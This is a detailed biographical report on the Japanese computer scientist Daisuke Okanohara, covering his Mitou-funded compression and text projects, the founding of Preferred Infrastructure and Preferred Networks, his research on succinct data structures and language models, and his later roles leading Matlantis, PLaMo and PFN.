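# Daisuke Okanohara: research, companies and books

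## Student years and the founding of two companies, 2006 to 2014

Daisuke Okanohara (岡野原大輔) is a Japanese computer scientist who co-founded Preferred Infrastructure (PFI) in 2006 and its successor, Preferred Networks (PFN), in 2014. He has been PFN's chief executive since November 2025. PFN is a Tokyo company that develops AI software, robots, and the chips and supercomputers that run AI. Much of its work uses deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. It also builds large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text and can therefore write and answer questions.

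Okanohara started with neither. As an undergraduate at the University of Tokyo he worked on data compression, with a government grant.

### Mitou and three projects on text

The grant came from Mitou (未踏, "unexplored"), a programme for young software developers that the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a Japanese government body, launched in 2000. IPA's *あなたの知らない「未踏」という世界* (2012), a brochure on the programme's first twelve years, traces Mitou to concern that Japan was importing about 72 times as much PC software as it exported around 2000. Mitou's designers noticed that most successful American software firms had begun with one or a few strong-minded engineers, so they decided to put public money into individuals instead of companies. Participants keep what they make and mostly decide how to spend the money, and the state expects its return in people, products, jobs and tax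 revenue.

Each participant works under a project manager, an established figure from a university or company who helps choose the entrants and takes responsibility for their projects. Under the 2012 rules, managers read the written applications, each from their own point of view, and interviewed the applicants who got through. Successful applicants signed a contract with IPA that paid them by the hour for up to 1,120 hours over about seven months. At the end, they presented their results in public and wrote a report, and the managers nominated the best participants for the title of "super creator". By then, IPA had counted 931 projects, about 1,500 participants and 238 super creators.

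Okanohara entered IPA's Mitou program in fiscal 2002 (April 2002 to March 2003) through Mitou Youth, a division for younger applicants. That year IPA admitted people under 30 to the division, capped each grant at 3 million yen and ran 23 projects under Ikuo Takeuchi, a computer scientist who had argued for the project-manager system from the beginning. IPA gave the super creator title to seven of the year's participants, including Okanohara's later colleague Shohei Hido, but not to Okanohara.

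In *Transforming AI into an infrastructure that supports society*, a 2026 interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun, Okanohara says that Mitou selected him three times. IPA's files confirm this with reports on three projects, each of which grew out of the one before.

In 2002, in *単語抽出法による次世代データ圧縮法の開発* ("Next-generation data compression by Word eXtraction method"), Okanohara criticized standard compression methods for using only the relation between a character and the ones just before it. Real data also has long-range structure, such as the opening and closing tags of a web page, but comparing every stretch of a file with every other takes too much computation. Picking two stretches means choosing four cutting points, so the number of comparisons grows with the fourth power of the file's length. If the program first divides the file into meaningful pieces, which he called units,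 it only has to compare pairs of units, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

His program found the units without a dictionary. It sorted every rotation of the text alphabetically, which brings repeated strings next to each other, and counted how many opening letters each line shared with its neighbour. In "abracadabra" this turns up "abra", twice. The harder part is deciding which candidates to use. A program that grabs "the" wherever it can will later break "they" into "the" and "y". Okanohara judged a division by the length of the text once each unit has a code that suits its frequency:

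L = −Σ log₂(cᵢ / k), summed over all k units in the divided text,

where cᵢ is the number of times the unit at position i occurs. Cut into abra, cad and abra, the example has k = 3 and comes to about 2.8 bits. Cut into single letters it comes to about 22.4. (The formula leaves out the list of units, which the receiver also needs, so on a string this short the gain is partly an illusion.)

To test this, he compressed a novel from a standard set of test files using the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a reversible reordering of a text's characters that makes it easier to compress. The novel compressed to 267,206 bytes when it was not first divided into units. Dividing it with his best scoring rule reduced this by about 6%, to 251,372 bytes, while a rule that considered only a unit's length increased it to 410,886. According to the report's English abstract, he beat the ordinary algorithms, but according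 to its closing section, the older methods could be called surpassed only after further analysis of the units, which was still in progress.

That further analysis became the next year's project. Okanohara's 2002 poster already listed it as a fiscal 2003 Mitou project in development, and by then compression had become secondary. The project, described in IPA's *汎用的データにおける確率的言語モデルの抽出とその利用* ("Extracting and using probabilistic language models in general-purpose data"), aimed to find structure in any kind of file without a dictionary, a grammar or labelled examples. A probabilistic language model estimates how likely one piece of text is to appear given others. Okanohara did this in 2003 by counting, whereas the large language models that PFN now trains use neural networks. One module sorted units into classes according to their neighbours. Given an English novel and no information about parts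 of speech, it produced one class made up mostly of nouns (time, hand, side, way, night) and another almost entirely of numerals. Another module looked for units that tend to appear together at a distance, and in a newspaper archive it found pairs such as "NTT" and "telephone". Okanohara acknowledged that his method was less accurate than supervised ones at splitting text into words and took more computation, and he called the whole project basic research with no prospect of general use as it stood.

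IPA's *文脈を考慮した文書分類* ("Context-aware document classification"), on the last project, gives no year but lists Okanohara as a member of the university's graduate school. He became a fourth-year undergraduate in April 2004, so he can hardly have been a graduate student before April 2005. Since PFI opened in March 2006, the project most likely belongs to fiscal 2004 or 2005.

Okanohara began with an objection to programs that classify documents by counting words. The right way to split a sentence into words depends on the purpose, and a genome has no words at all. He proposed using every substring as evidence, which a suffix array makes possible. A suffix array lists all the positions in a text, sorted alphabetically by what follows each position, so that every occurrence of a given string sits in one block of the list. But it takes 5 to 9 bytes of memory for each byte of text, and the more powerful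 suffix tree takes 10 to 100. Okanohara wrote a library of compressed versions that need 0.3 to 1 byte and about 2 bytes respectively. He estimated that building a compressed index of the human genome the usual way would take 14.5 gigabytes of working memory. His own method took about 1.3 gigabytes, which fitted in a PC.

On the project's poster, Okanohara said his library could handle roughly 10 to 100 times as much data as earlier methods. The poster's chart shows a smaller gain of about seven times. With 4 gigabytes of memory, his library could handle 5,700 megabytes of data, compared with 800 for plain suffix arrays. Searching for a ten-character pattern took 7 microseconds, compared with 56 for an earlier compressed suffix array.

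He also wrote a search server and client to demonstrate the speed, and they returned most results within a few milliseconds. This is the closest thing in IPA's files to the search engine that both founders remember. Okanohara told Gakusei Shinbun that the results of his final Mitou project led to PFI's search business. The claim is plausible because he built a fast index, even though the project's official subject was classification.

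### Preferred Infrastructure

Okanohara met Toru Nishikawa, his partner in both companies, in their first-year class at the university. The only source for how the company came about is Nishikawa's account in METI Journal's *‘Unicorn’ president believes passion, obsession drive innovation* (2020). Okanohara wanted to run an application on the search engine he had written under Mitou. Nishikawa helped, and as they worked, they began to discuss building a more sophisticated engine and starting a business around it. Nishikawa had been considering a job at IBM or Intel, but part-time work at a small biotechnology company changed his mind by showing him that a small team could work on what it liked in the way it liked.

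They founded PFI in March 2006, while they were students, with Kazuki Ota, Jiro Nishitoba and several others. Ota became chief technology officer. Some of the group had represented Japan at the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Okanohara stayed at the university for a doctorate.

By Nishikawa's account, the business had a difficult start. He had little money, every founder was an engineer, and they had "zero knowledge about making money", or even about how to set up a company. He says the company would not have been possible without Mitou, which had accepted a project of his own in fiscal 2005 and put the founders in touch with people who could advise on law, finance and intellectual property. One accounting firm from those days was still working for him in 2020. Nishikawa had reason to express gratitude, since METI Journal belongs to the ministry behind Mitou and Takeuchi conducted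 the interview, but the details he gives are specific. Okanohara gave a slightly more favorable account of his own preparation, telling Gakusei Shinbun that he had learned the foundations of management as vice president of a student English club, where he ran a retreat for more than 100 people.

Okanohara spent one or two months as an intern at Google's American headquarters, working on a real product. He says the development process impressed him so much that he adopted it at his own company soon after he came home, but he does not describe the process or give the year of the internship. Tim Romero, who interviewed him for the podcast *Disrupting Japan*, writes in the show notes that the internship changed Okanohara's outlook on AI.

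PFI's main product was Sedue, a search engine for large collections of text. Around 2008 it also offered Reflexa, which searched by association; Viim, which searched images by category; and Hotate, which recommended related articles. In July 2008 the web company Hatena began using PFI's technology to show related entries in its bookmarking service, and in June 2010 the library catalogue Webcat Plus adopted Sedue. By the summer of 2014 PFI had about thirty people and was selling language software as a service, mostly to the media. Its customers included the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, the magazine Nikkei Business, the public broadcaster NHK and the telephone company NTT Communications, according to *Japanese big data startup could be worth $200M* (2014). The headline's $200M is an estimate of what the company might sell for, but the founders were not selling.

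PFI moved into machine learning through hiring as much as through its products. Hido was researching machine learning at IBM's Tokyo laboratory when he heard that PFI was about to start a business in the field, and he left to join. *未踏修了生のいま*, IPA's newsletter on former Mitou participants, describes him as an executive officer who spent more than ten years applying AI to manufacturing before he moved to the air-conditioner maker Daikin in 2023, so he must have joined by 2013. PFI was therefore already working in machine learning before its founders set up a separate company for it.

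### The split of 2014

Okanohara told Gakusei Shinbun that he came to believe in AI because computers had become about 1.5 times faster every year for decades. People mocked the field as "artificial unintelligence" at the time, but he concluded that AI would one day be part of society's infrastructure. According to the interview, he expected computers to become hundreds of millions of times faster in 10 or 20 years. That figure is too high for the rate he gives, which would make them about 58 times faster after ten years and about 3,300 times faster after twenty. A hundred-million-fold gain would take some 45 years. The error may come from the translation, and it doesn't undermine his argument, which needs only steady exponential growth.

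AlexNet, a deep neural network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 by a wide margin, turned the belief into a plan. Okanohara says that he and Nishikawa decided to commit entirely to deep learning, and that they separated off the search engine and their other existing businesses to do so. He was recalling this some twelve years later, and this report has no document from 2012 or 2013 to confirm it. He calls AlexNet a "shock", but the decision may have been slower than that word suggests, since well over a year passed between the contest and the founding of the new company.

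PFN was founded on 26 March 2014 as a separate company from PFI, with Nishikawa at its head. PFI kept its search and language software and the customers for it, and the press still covered it as an active business that July. PFN applied deep learning to physical industries, at first mainly transport, manufacturing and medicine. Its early slogan was "edge-heavy computing", meaning that cars, robots and other devices should work together to process much of their data themselves instead of sending it all to a distant data centre. Okanohara says that few companies were trying this at the time because of the expense and the years it would take. On 1 October 2014, PFN began joint research with Toyota and announced an investment of 200 million yen from the telecommunications group NTT.

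PFI kept its search business for two and a half years after the split. On 31 October 2016 it transferred Sedue, the product it had started with, to Retrieva, a company that Nishitoba and other PFI employees had set up. Ota had left earlier and founded the data company Treasure Data in 2011. Later accounts often treat the two Preferred companies as one. IPA, for example, describes PFI as "now Preferred Networks", which is fair for Okanohara, Nishikawa and Hido, who moved there, but not for Sedue.

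## Research on string algorithms and learning from text

Okanohara published most of his academic work between 2005 and 2011, while he was building up PFI. His two senior collaborators were Kunihiko Sadakane, a specialist in compressed indexes then at Kyushu University, and Jun'ichi Tsujii, a computational linguist at the universities of Tokyo and Manchester. He worked with Sadakane on ways to store and search very long texts, and with Tsujii on programs that learn from text.

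Both kinds of work were limited by memory, as his last Mitou project had been. In IPA's report on that project, Okanohara says he aimed to process several gigabytes to several hundred gigabytes of text on an ordinary PC. Search engines usually index the places where each word occurs, which doesn't help with counting arbitrary strings. A suffix array makes the counting easy but soon becomes too large for a PC's memory. His compressed library reduced the memory needed, but 100 gigabytes of text would still have taken about 70 gigabytes, far more than a PC then had. He planned to publish the techniques, and one technique, which he called Vertical Code, appeared in a 2006 paper with Sadakane.

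### Rank, select and succinct data structures

Suppose a program joins a million documents into one long text and stores the set of positions where they start. It will repeatedly need two queries on this set. Rank(x) counts the members that are at most x, which identifies the document containing a match at position x. Select(i) returns the i-th smallest member, which is where document i starts.

The simplest way to store the set is a row of bits, one for every position in the text, with a 1 wherever a document starts. To answer rank queries quickly, the program stores running totals at regular intervals and counts only the 1s since the last total. But nearly all the bits are 0, which wastes space. Ordinary compression would shrink the row to a small fraction of its size, but finding the millionth 1 would then require unpacking everything before it.

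A succinct data structure takes little space and still answers queries quickly. Telling L possible objects apart requires at least log₂ L bits. A succinct representation uses (1 + o(1)) log₂ L bits, where o(1) is an overhead that becomes negligible as the data grows.

Theorists had designed compressed structures that answered rank and select queries in constant time, but nobody had a practical implementation. In *Practical Entropy-Compressed Rank/Select Dictionary* (2006), Okanohara and Sadakane pointed out that at realistic sizes the overhead could be as large as the compressed data itself. They proposed four designs, the most compact of which was the "sarray", for sparse sets.

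### The sarray

The sarray stores a set of m numbers, all below n. It writes each number in binary and splits it into a high part and a low part. It stores the low part, which has log₂(n/m) bits rounded up, unchanged. The high parts never decrease in sorted order and take few different values, so a single bit string H of about 2m bits can hold all of them. For each possible high part, in increasing order, H has a 1 for each number with that high part, followed by a 0.

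For example, the set {3, 18, 21, 50} is drawn from the 64 numbers 0 to 63, so n/m is 16 and the low parts have four bits. Dividing each number by 16 gives high parts of 0, 1, 1 and 3 and low parts of 3, 2, 5 and 2. H encodes the four groups as 10, 110, 0 (the third group is empty) and 10, which join to give 10110010.

To find member 2, counting from zero, the program looks for 1 number 2 in H, which stands at position 3. Two of the three bits before it are 1s that belong to earlier members. The remaining bit is a 0, which means that one group has ended and the high part is 1. The low part is 5, so the member is (3 − 2) × 16 + 5 = 21. In general, with w low bits and a list of low parts called Low,

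select(i) = (select(i, H) − i) × 2ʷ + Low[i].

The sarray takes 16 bits for the low parts and 8 for H, for a total of 24 bits instead of 64, not counting the small index that locates 1s in H. There are 635,376 ways to pick four numbers out of 64, so the theoretical minimum is 20 bits.

Rank takes more work. To count the members up to 20, which has high part 1 and low part 4, the program jumps to the second group in H, finds that one member comes before it, and then compares the group's low parts with 4 one at a time. The first, 2, is small enough and the next, 5, is not, so the count is two. Binary search would have a better worst case, but Okanohara and Sadakane found this scan faster in practice.

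The split turns a long, sparse row of bits into a short, dense one, which is easier to index. For H they used a companion structure called the darray. In their tests, it recorded the position of every 1,024th 1 bit. If a group of 1,024 ones spanned more than 65,536 bits, it recorded all their positions. Otherwise, it recorded every 32nd position and scanned for the rest.

Robert Fano and Peter Elias had already described this split in the early 1970s, and computer scientists now call it the Elias–Fano code. Okanohara and Sadakane cite neither, so they may have found it independently. Their contribution was to combine it with a practical index and compare the result with other methods.

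The other three designs use different ideas:

- Vertical Code, or vcode, stores the gaps between successive members in small blocks. It puts the first binary digits of all the gaps in a block side by side, then the second digits, and so on, so that a program can add up several gaps by counting 1s in a few bytes. In the Mitou project, Okanohara had credited this code with making his library about ten times as fast as earlier compressed ones.
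- Recrank cuts the row into blocks, drops the blocks that contain only 0s, notes which ones it dropped, and repeats the process until the remainder is dense.
- Esp compresses each block separately but does without pointers to the blocks. It works out an upper limit on the space that the earlier blocks need from the number of 1s in them, and places the next block there.

### Size and speed

Okanohara and Sadakane tested the designs on arrays of about 10 million bits, with 100 million random queries of each kind. They compared the sizes with the entropy,

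nH₀ = m log₂(n/m) + (n − m) log₂(n/(n − m)),

which is roughly the least space possible for a method that knows only the proportion of 1s. The sizes below are percentages of the original array.

| Method | 1% ones | 5% ones |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8.08 | 28.64 |
| sarray | 10.13 | 40.59 |
| vcode | 15.05 | 62.25 |
| recrank | 15.83 | 49.32 |
| esp | 17.02 | 42.67 |
| Uncompressed array with index (2005) | 137.5 | 137.5 |

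When 1% of the positions in the original array are members, the sarray uses seven low bits and about two bits of H for each member, or 9% of the original array's size. The index accounts for most of the remaining 1.13%.

The last row shows a method by Rodrigo González, Gonzalo Navarro and others that stores the whole array plus running totals. It takes the same space however few 1s there are, so it was easy to beat on size but much harder to beat on speed. The sarray was the fastest method for select at every density, but for rank the older uncompressed methods shared first place with the darray, which is also uncompressed. According to the paper's abstract, the new structures are superior in both size and query time, which overstates the results for rank.

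A 10-million-bit array also takes up only 1.3 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes Okanohara had in mind. According to the paper, most of the methods behaved similarly at other lengths, but it omits those results for lack of space.

Ten years later, Grabowski and Raniszewski (2016), in *Rank and select*, credited Okanohara and Sadakane with the first practical compressed structures for rank and select queries. By then, others had improved on their designs for dense data. On arrays half full of 1s, the 2006 designs answered in a few tenths of a microsecond and took about 25% extra space. Sebastiano Vigna matched that speed with about half the extra space, and Navarro and Eliana Providel cut it to about 10%, with rank taking about 0.4 microseconds and select up to 1 microsecond. In Grabowski and Raniszewski's own tests, the best choice depended on the data.

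The sarray lasted longer on sparse sets, where it had always been strongest. *From Theory to Practice* (Gog, Beller and colleagues, 2013) presented SDSL, a library of ready-made succinct structures. Its Elias–Fano bit vector, sd_vector, is named after "sdarray", the 2006 paper's joint name for sarray and darray. One test collection was a copy of English Wikipedia with 3.9 million documents and 8.9 billion characters. The paper gives the space needed to mark the document boundaries as N(2 + log₂(n/N)) bits for N documents and n characters, which is the sarray's formula. That is about 6.4 megabytes, compared with 1.1 gigabytes for a plain row of bits.

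### Building the Burrows–Wheeler transform

Rank is also the basic step in searching a text through its Burrows–Wheeler transform. Computing the transform of "abracadabra" involves adding an end mark, #, that sorts before every letter, and then sorting the suffixes of the text alphabetically. The transform consists of the characters that come just before each suffix, in that order.

| Row | Letter before | Text from here on |
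|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | # |
| 1 | r | a# |
| 2 | d | abra# |
| 3 | # | abracadabra# |
| 4 | r | acadabra# |
| 5 | c | adabra# |
| 6 | a | bra# |
| 7 | a | bracadabra# |
| 8 | a | cadabra# |
| 9 | a | dabra# |
| 10 | b | ra# |
| 11 | b | racadabra# |

The column reads ard#rcaaaabb from top to bottom. The transform helps compression because it groups letters that precede similar text, such as the four a's and two b's here. A program can also search the column without restoring the original text. To count "bra", it starts from the last letter. Rows 1 to 5 begin with "a", and two of them are preceded by "r", which leads to the two rows that begin with "ra". Both of those are preceded by "b", so "bra" occurs twice. Each step only requires counting how often a letter appears in the column up to a certain row, which is a rank query.

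Making the column is the difficult part. The usual method builds the whole suffix array, reads off the letters and throws the array away. For a genome of 3 billion letters, each entry in the suffix array is a position that takes 32 bits, while each letter of the result takes 2, so the array is 16 times as large as the result. Earlier researchers had avoided the suffix array by building the transform piece by piece, but this took time proportional to n log n for a text of length n.

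In 2009 Okanohara and Sadakane published an algorithm that builds the transform directly in linear time. They adapted induced sorting, a way of building suffix arrays. Once a program knows the order of some suffixes, it can place the suffixes that start one letter earlier by looking only at that extra letter. Their version needs O(n log σ log log_σ n) bits of working space, where σ is the number of different characters, which they said was the smallest among known linear-time algorithms. For the genome this is about 8 bits per letter, against 32 for the suffix array, though O notation leaves out a constant factor that could narrow the gap.

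Okanohara's Mitou library had already built its human genome index using less than 4 bits of memory per letter, with a technique he called "Incremental BWT". If that technique was incremental in the same sense as the earlier direct methods, the 2009 work improved guaranteed running time more than memory use.

### Every substring as evidence

With Tsujii, Okanohara developed his Mitou idea of classifying documents by all their substrings, first in a Japanese technical report of September 2008 and then in the data-mining conference paper *Text Categorization with All Substring Features* (2009). Useful evidence is often shorter or longer than a word, such as part of a word, an e-mail signature or a page template. But the number of substrings grows with the square of a document's length, too fast for a program to learn a weight for each.

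Most of them are redundant, however. In "abracadabra", nine different substrings occur more than once: a, b, r, ab, br, ra, abr, bra and abra. Every "br" is part of an "abra", so counting "br" adds nothing to a count of "abra". Okanohara and Tsujii kept only maximal substrings, which occur less often if any character is added at either end. Here, only "a", which occurs five times, and "abra", which occurs twice, are maximal. The number of maximal substrings grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and a program can list them in linear time with an extended suffix array.

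The classifier then learns a weight for each maximal substring under L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. Only a short list of substrings remains, so classifying a new document is fast. Okanohara and Tsujii reported higher accuracy than with the usual word counts. They also showed that the method can use word-based information, such as the output of a program that divides Japanese sentences into words.

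In *Documents as a Bag of Maximal Substrings* (2011), Masada, Shibata and Oguri tried the same features on a different task, grouping news articles without labelled examples. On 52,730 Korean articles, maximal substrings did as well as words from a dictionary-based program. On 20,127 Chinese articles, they did worse than words from a program trained on hand-divided text, though a quarter of the runs using substrings beat the average for words. Extracting the substrings took a few minutes on a PC and needed no dictionary. But there were so many that the researchers had to discard the rarest and most common, and the best cut-off points differed between the two collections. The results support Okanohara's idea mainly for languages that lack a good program for dividing text into words.

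### A language model trained on false sentences

In 2007 Okanohara and Tsujii turned to a different question, whether a program can tell if a sentence is correct. The standard language model of the time, the n-gram model, estimated the probability of each word from the few words before it. These probabilities don't reliably show whether a whole sentence is correct. A short sentence made of common words gets a high probability even if it is wrong, and a sentence without a verb can too.

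A classifier trained on correct and incorrect sentences could look at a whole sentence at once, but collections of text contain almost no incorrect ones. Speech recognition researchers could use their systems' wrong guesses, but this tied the resulting model to that application. In *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, Okanohara and Tsujii (2007) generated incorrect sentences with a trigram model, which draws each word at random based on the previous two. The resulting sentences sound plausible over any few words but make no sense as a whole. One ends "elements of decoration of this peanut-shaped to priorities tasks across both target countries".

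They first checked that the invented sentences were wrong. A native English speaker labelled a sample of real and invented sentences with only one mistake, taking about 25 seconds per sentence. Two non-native speakers scored 67% and 70%. Two parsers, programs that work out grammatical structure, rejected only one sentence in a test sample, and it was a real one, so they could not be used to tell real sentences from invented ones.

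The classifier gives a sentence s the score f(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) records the sentence's features and w holds their weights. It labels the sentence correct if the score is positive. Okanohara and Tsujii tried three kinds of features: sequences of three words, sequences of three parts of speech, and pairs of classes from a model that cuts a sentence into chunks and groups the chunks by their neighbours. The third kind is close to what Okanohara had built for Mitou in 2003. They trained the classifier on about half a million sentences, a mix of real ones from the British National Corpus and invented ones.

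The classifier did little better than guessing when it added up the evidence from each feature separately, with accuracies between 51% and 54%. When it could weigh combinations of up to three features, accuracy rose to 73.65% with word sequences and 74.11% with chunk classes. The chunk classes needed about 200,000 features, compared with nearly 16 million for word sequences. Weighing combinations also increased training time on word sequences from just over two minutes to more than five and a half hours, and training on the best chunk classes took over nine and a half hours. An index from each feature to the stored examples that contain it, a technique from search engines, cut training time on a smaller set from 37,666 seconds to 4,665.

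The classifier's 74% accuracy was far below the native speaker's, although it was still rising as the training set grew. The classifier had also learned to recognize only the mistakes of a trigram model, which differ from the mistakes people make. Okanohara and Tsujii acknowledged that it might miss other kinds of incorrect sentence, but said an ordinary n-gram model could filter those out. They didn't test this, and they left uses such as translation, speech recognition and spelling correction for later.

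### The doctorate and the last papers

Okanohara's other work with Tsujii's group was on similar problems. *Publikationen von Okanohara, D*, a list from NaCTeM, the British text-mining centre where Tsujii also worked, begins with a 2005 paper on scoring reviews by how favourable they are. Later papers dealt with finding names in text and linking biology articles to hand-made diagrams of cell processes. In a project that Tsujii led from 2006 to 2010, his team processed and indexed 20 million medical abstracts in less than a week.

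Okanohara received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2010. Tsujii was probably his supervisor, since Okanohara had a web page at Tsujii's laboratory by the time of his last Mitou report and Tsujii co-wrote most of his papers on language. In June of that year he returned to the university as a member of PFI to give a 50-minute invited talk. *Large-Scale String Processing* (Okanohara, 2010) surveyed the latest methods for handling strings and their use in machine learning, bringing together his work with Sadakane and with Tsujii. He later wrote a book on string analysis.

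The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, has five papers under *Daisuke Okanohara*. He wrote the most recent, from 2011, with Hiroyuki Tokunaga and Shinsuke Mori. It deals with converting typed phonetic characters into the right mixture of Japanese scripts.

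## Posts at Preferred Networks and the subsidiaries he has headed

Okanohara has helped to lead PFN since he and Nishikawa founded it in 2014, but his title has changed four times.

| From | Title at PFN |
|---|---|
| Before June 2020 | Representative director and executive vice president |
| June 2020 | Chief operating officer |
| 21 December 2021 | Chief executive researcher |
| 28 February 2025 | Chief technology officer and chief executive researcher |
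| 26 November 2025 | Chief executive officer |

"Representative director" is the only one of these titles with a legal meaning; the others describe jobs inside the company. Under Japanese company law, a representative director has authority to act for the company, for instance by signing contracts that bind it, and a company can have more than one.

PFN dropped "representative director" from Okanohara's English title in 2020, but he kept the position. He still used the title in *今後の生成AIに必要な研究開発* ("Research and development needed for generative AI", 2024), his slides for a science ministry panel, and PFN's Japanese biographies of July 2025 give it to both founders. Each of them could therefore act for PFN, which fits the company's account of how they worked. PFN said in its 2020 announcement, *Notice Regarding Title Name Changes*, that the two made critical decisions together "as partners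 without distinction of rank" and that the new titles would not change this.

Preferred Networks created the post of chief executive researcher for Okanohara to strengthen its research and development, according to its *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2021). Kiyoshi Yamamoto, until then chief financial officer, took over as chief operating officer. The Japanese title, 最高研究責任者, translates more naturally as "chief research officer", which some English pages use.

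In February 2025 Okanohara also became chief technology officer, responsible for PFN's technology strategy. He would continue to make the group's critical decisions jointly with Nishikawa, according to Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Change* (2025).

### The change of leadership in November 2025

Nine months later, PFN gave the founders separate jobs. Under its *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025), Okanohara took charge of top management decisions and technology development. Nishikawa became chairman, responsible for long-term strategy, outside relationships, company culture and staff development. PFN said it wanted faster development, stronger execution and better governance. It did not repeat its earlier statement that the two would decide everything jointly, though both stayed on the board.

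As chief executive, Okanohara named three priorities for PFN, without setting targets or deadlines: to deliver measurable results in industry and society; to build a team in which people from different backgrounds respect one another and take on ambitious challenges; and to lead "the global evolution driven by AI" while giving customers the best experience.

Naoto Ono, who had joined in April 2025 to run corporate planning, became chief operating officer. PFN's notice lists Ono's old post as chief technology officer, almost certainly by mistake, since Okanohara held that post. Okanohara may have kept it, as Matlantis's biography of him gives him both titles and Preferred Networks' *Leadership* page names nobody else as chief technology officer. The six directors listed on that page are the two founders and the four members of an audit and supervisory committee. Hiroshi Maruyama, a former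 director of IBM's Tokyo research laboratory, has chaired the committee since September 2025.

### What he directed

According to PFN's biographies of its founders, published with Nishikawa and Okanohara's *Co-Founders' Message*, Okanohara led research and business efforts in generative AI, including PLaMo (PFN's family of large language models) and Matlantis (its software for simulating materials atom by atom). According to the same biographies, Nishikawa led the work on MN-3, a supercomputer built on PFN's own MN-Core processors. MN-3 topped the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, three times.

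Preferred Networks' *Milestones and Awards* lists the deep learning framework Chainer (2015) and Optuna (2020), which tunes the settings of machine-learning programs, but the company doesn't attribute either to Okanohara personally.

In May 2024 he listed himself as a director, but not president, of Preferred Robotics, the group's robot maker. His later biographies leave out the directorship, so he may no longer hold it. HAPiiBOT, a cleaning robot the company developed with the manufacturer Amano, went on sale in October 2022. In May 2023 the company launched Kachaka, a small home robot that moves furniture.

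### Matlantis

PFN developed the Matlantis software jointly with the oil company ENEOS. In June 2019, PFN had formed a capital and business alliance with ENEOS's parent, then called JXTG Holdings. A PFN subsidiary, Preferred Computational Chemistry, launched the software in July 2021. PFN renamed the subsidiary Matlantis Corporation between May 2024, when Okanohara's slides used the old name, and July 2025, when company biographies used the new one. Okanohara was its president by May 2024 and still is. His Matlantis biography credits him with driving the software's commercialization, not with inventing it.

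The software has to calculate the forces between atoms. In principle, a program can do this using quantum mechanics, by solving equations for the electrons around any arrangement of atomic nuclei to find the total energy. The usual method, density functional theory (DFT), simplifies the problem by working with the overall density of the electrons, but it is still slow. With standard methods, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long.

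Matlantis replaces most of this work with a graph neural network, a network that operates on points and the links between them. Such a network typically works like this:

1. Researchers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms and record the results. PFN used molecules, crystals, clusters, surfaces, molecules attached to surfaces, and disordered structures.
2. The program turns each arrangement into a graph. Every atom is a point labelled with its chemical element, and links join atoms that are close together.
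3. The network passes information along the links several times, so that its description of each atom comes to reflect the atom's surroundings. It then estimates each atom's share of the energy, eᵢ, and adds the shares up: E = Σ eᵢ.
4. Training adjusts the network until its results match those from DFT.
5. For a new arrangement, the program calculates E and also how E would change if each atom moved slightly. This gives the force on each atom, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ, where rᵢ is the atom's position.

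If moving an atom 0.01 ångströms to the right lowers the energy by 0.02 electronvolts, the force on it is about 2 electronvolts per ångström to the right. A simulation moves every atom a tiny distance according to the force on it, recalculates the forces and repeats.

Each step typically covers about a femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes a million steps. If DFT needed one minute per step, the simulation would take almost two years. With a trained network, the researchers run the DFT calculations once, in advance, and every later user benefits.

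According to Okanohara's 2024 slides, PFN's advance computation took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 2,000 years. He said Matlantis could then handle any combination of 72 elements with the accuracy of DFT, 20 million times faster. At that speed, Matlantis would finish a two-month DFT calculation in about a quarter of a second.

The speed figure depends on the number of atoms in the system, which the slides don't give, because DFT slows down much more than a neural network does as that number grows. The accuracy figure refers to agreement with DFT, not with laboratory measurements. DFT is itself an approximation, and a network that learns from it will normally reproduce its errors.

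Nearly 80 companies and other organizations were using Matlantis by May 2024. Okanohara put the total at 18 trillion simulated atoms a year, presumably counting the same atom again whenever the software recalculates it. The applications he listed included catalysts, batteries, semiconductors, alloys and lubricants.

He also demonstrated Matlantis combined with a language model. A user asked in Japanese for a program that would replace one atom on a reaction path with iron, cobalt or platinum, calculate the energy barrier in each case, and plot the results. The language model wrote the program, and iron looked promising in the simulation. Users would still need to know which question to ask, but they could know much less about programming for computational chemistry.

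### Preferred Elements and PLaMo

Okanohara was also president of Preferred Elements, a wholly owned subsidiary that PFN set up in November 2023 to develop and sell multimodal foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that handle images or sound as well as text. In October 2023, a month before setting up the subsidiary, PFN had released PLaMo-13B, an open-source language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

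In February 2024 Preferred Elements started work on a model with 100 billion parameters, according to Preferred Networks (2024). The work was part of GENIAC, a government programme for Japanese generative AI, and had funding from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government body that supports industrial research.

By mid-May the company had finished the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general data. The model scored 0.71 on Jaster, a set of Japanese-language tests, with four worked examples in each prompt, according to Preferred Elements' progress report. The developers planned to spend the next two months training it to follow instructions, and aimed for the best results on Japanese benchmarks. LAION, a public image collection, was no longer available, which disrupted the image work and forced the developers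 to revise their targets.

They had also scheduled about a month, from mid-July to 15 August, for tests of a model with a trillion parameters. It would use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Okanohara presented this more ambitiously in his May slides, as a model in the world's largest class, and compared it with an estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4. PFN's list of milestones includes no release of a trillion-parameter model. It does include PLaMo Lite, a small model for devices, in August 2024, and the flagship PLaMo Prime in November. (PFN elsewhere dates the release of PLaMo Prime's programming interface to December.)

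PFN then focused on improving smaller models. GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) introduces Shuji Suzuki and Kaizaburo Chubachi as two of the people behind PLaMo. Their next goal was to match the 100-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one and cut running costs by more than 90%.

According to NEDO's summary of the project, the developers first used language models to produce high-quality training data. They then trained a model with 31 billion parameters, starting from the weights of a smaller model, which saves computation. They pruned the larger model, removing the less useful parts, to get a new starting point for the 8-billion-parameter model. Finally, they retrained that model with the larger one as its teacher, a technique called distillation. The project aimed to match models up to about ten times the size.

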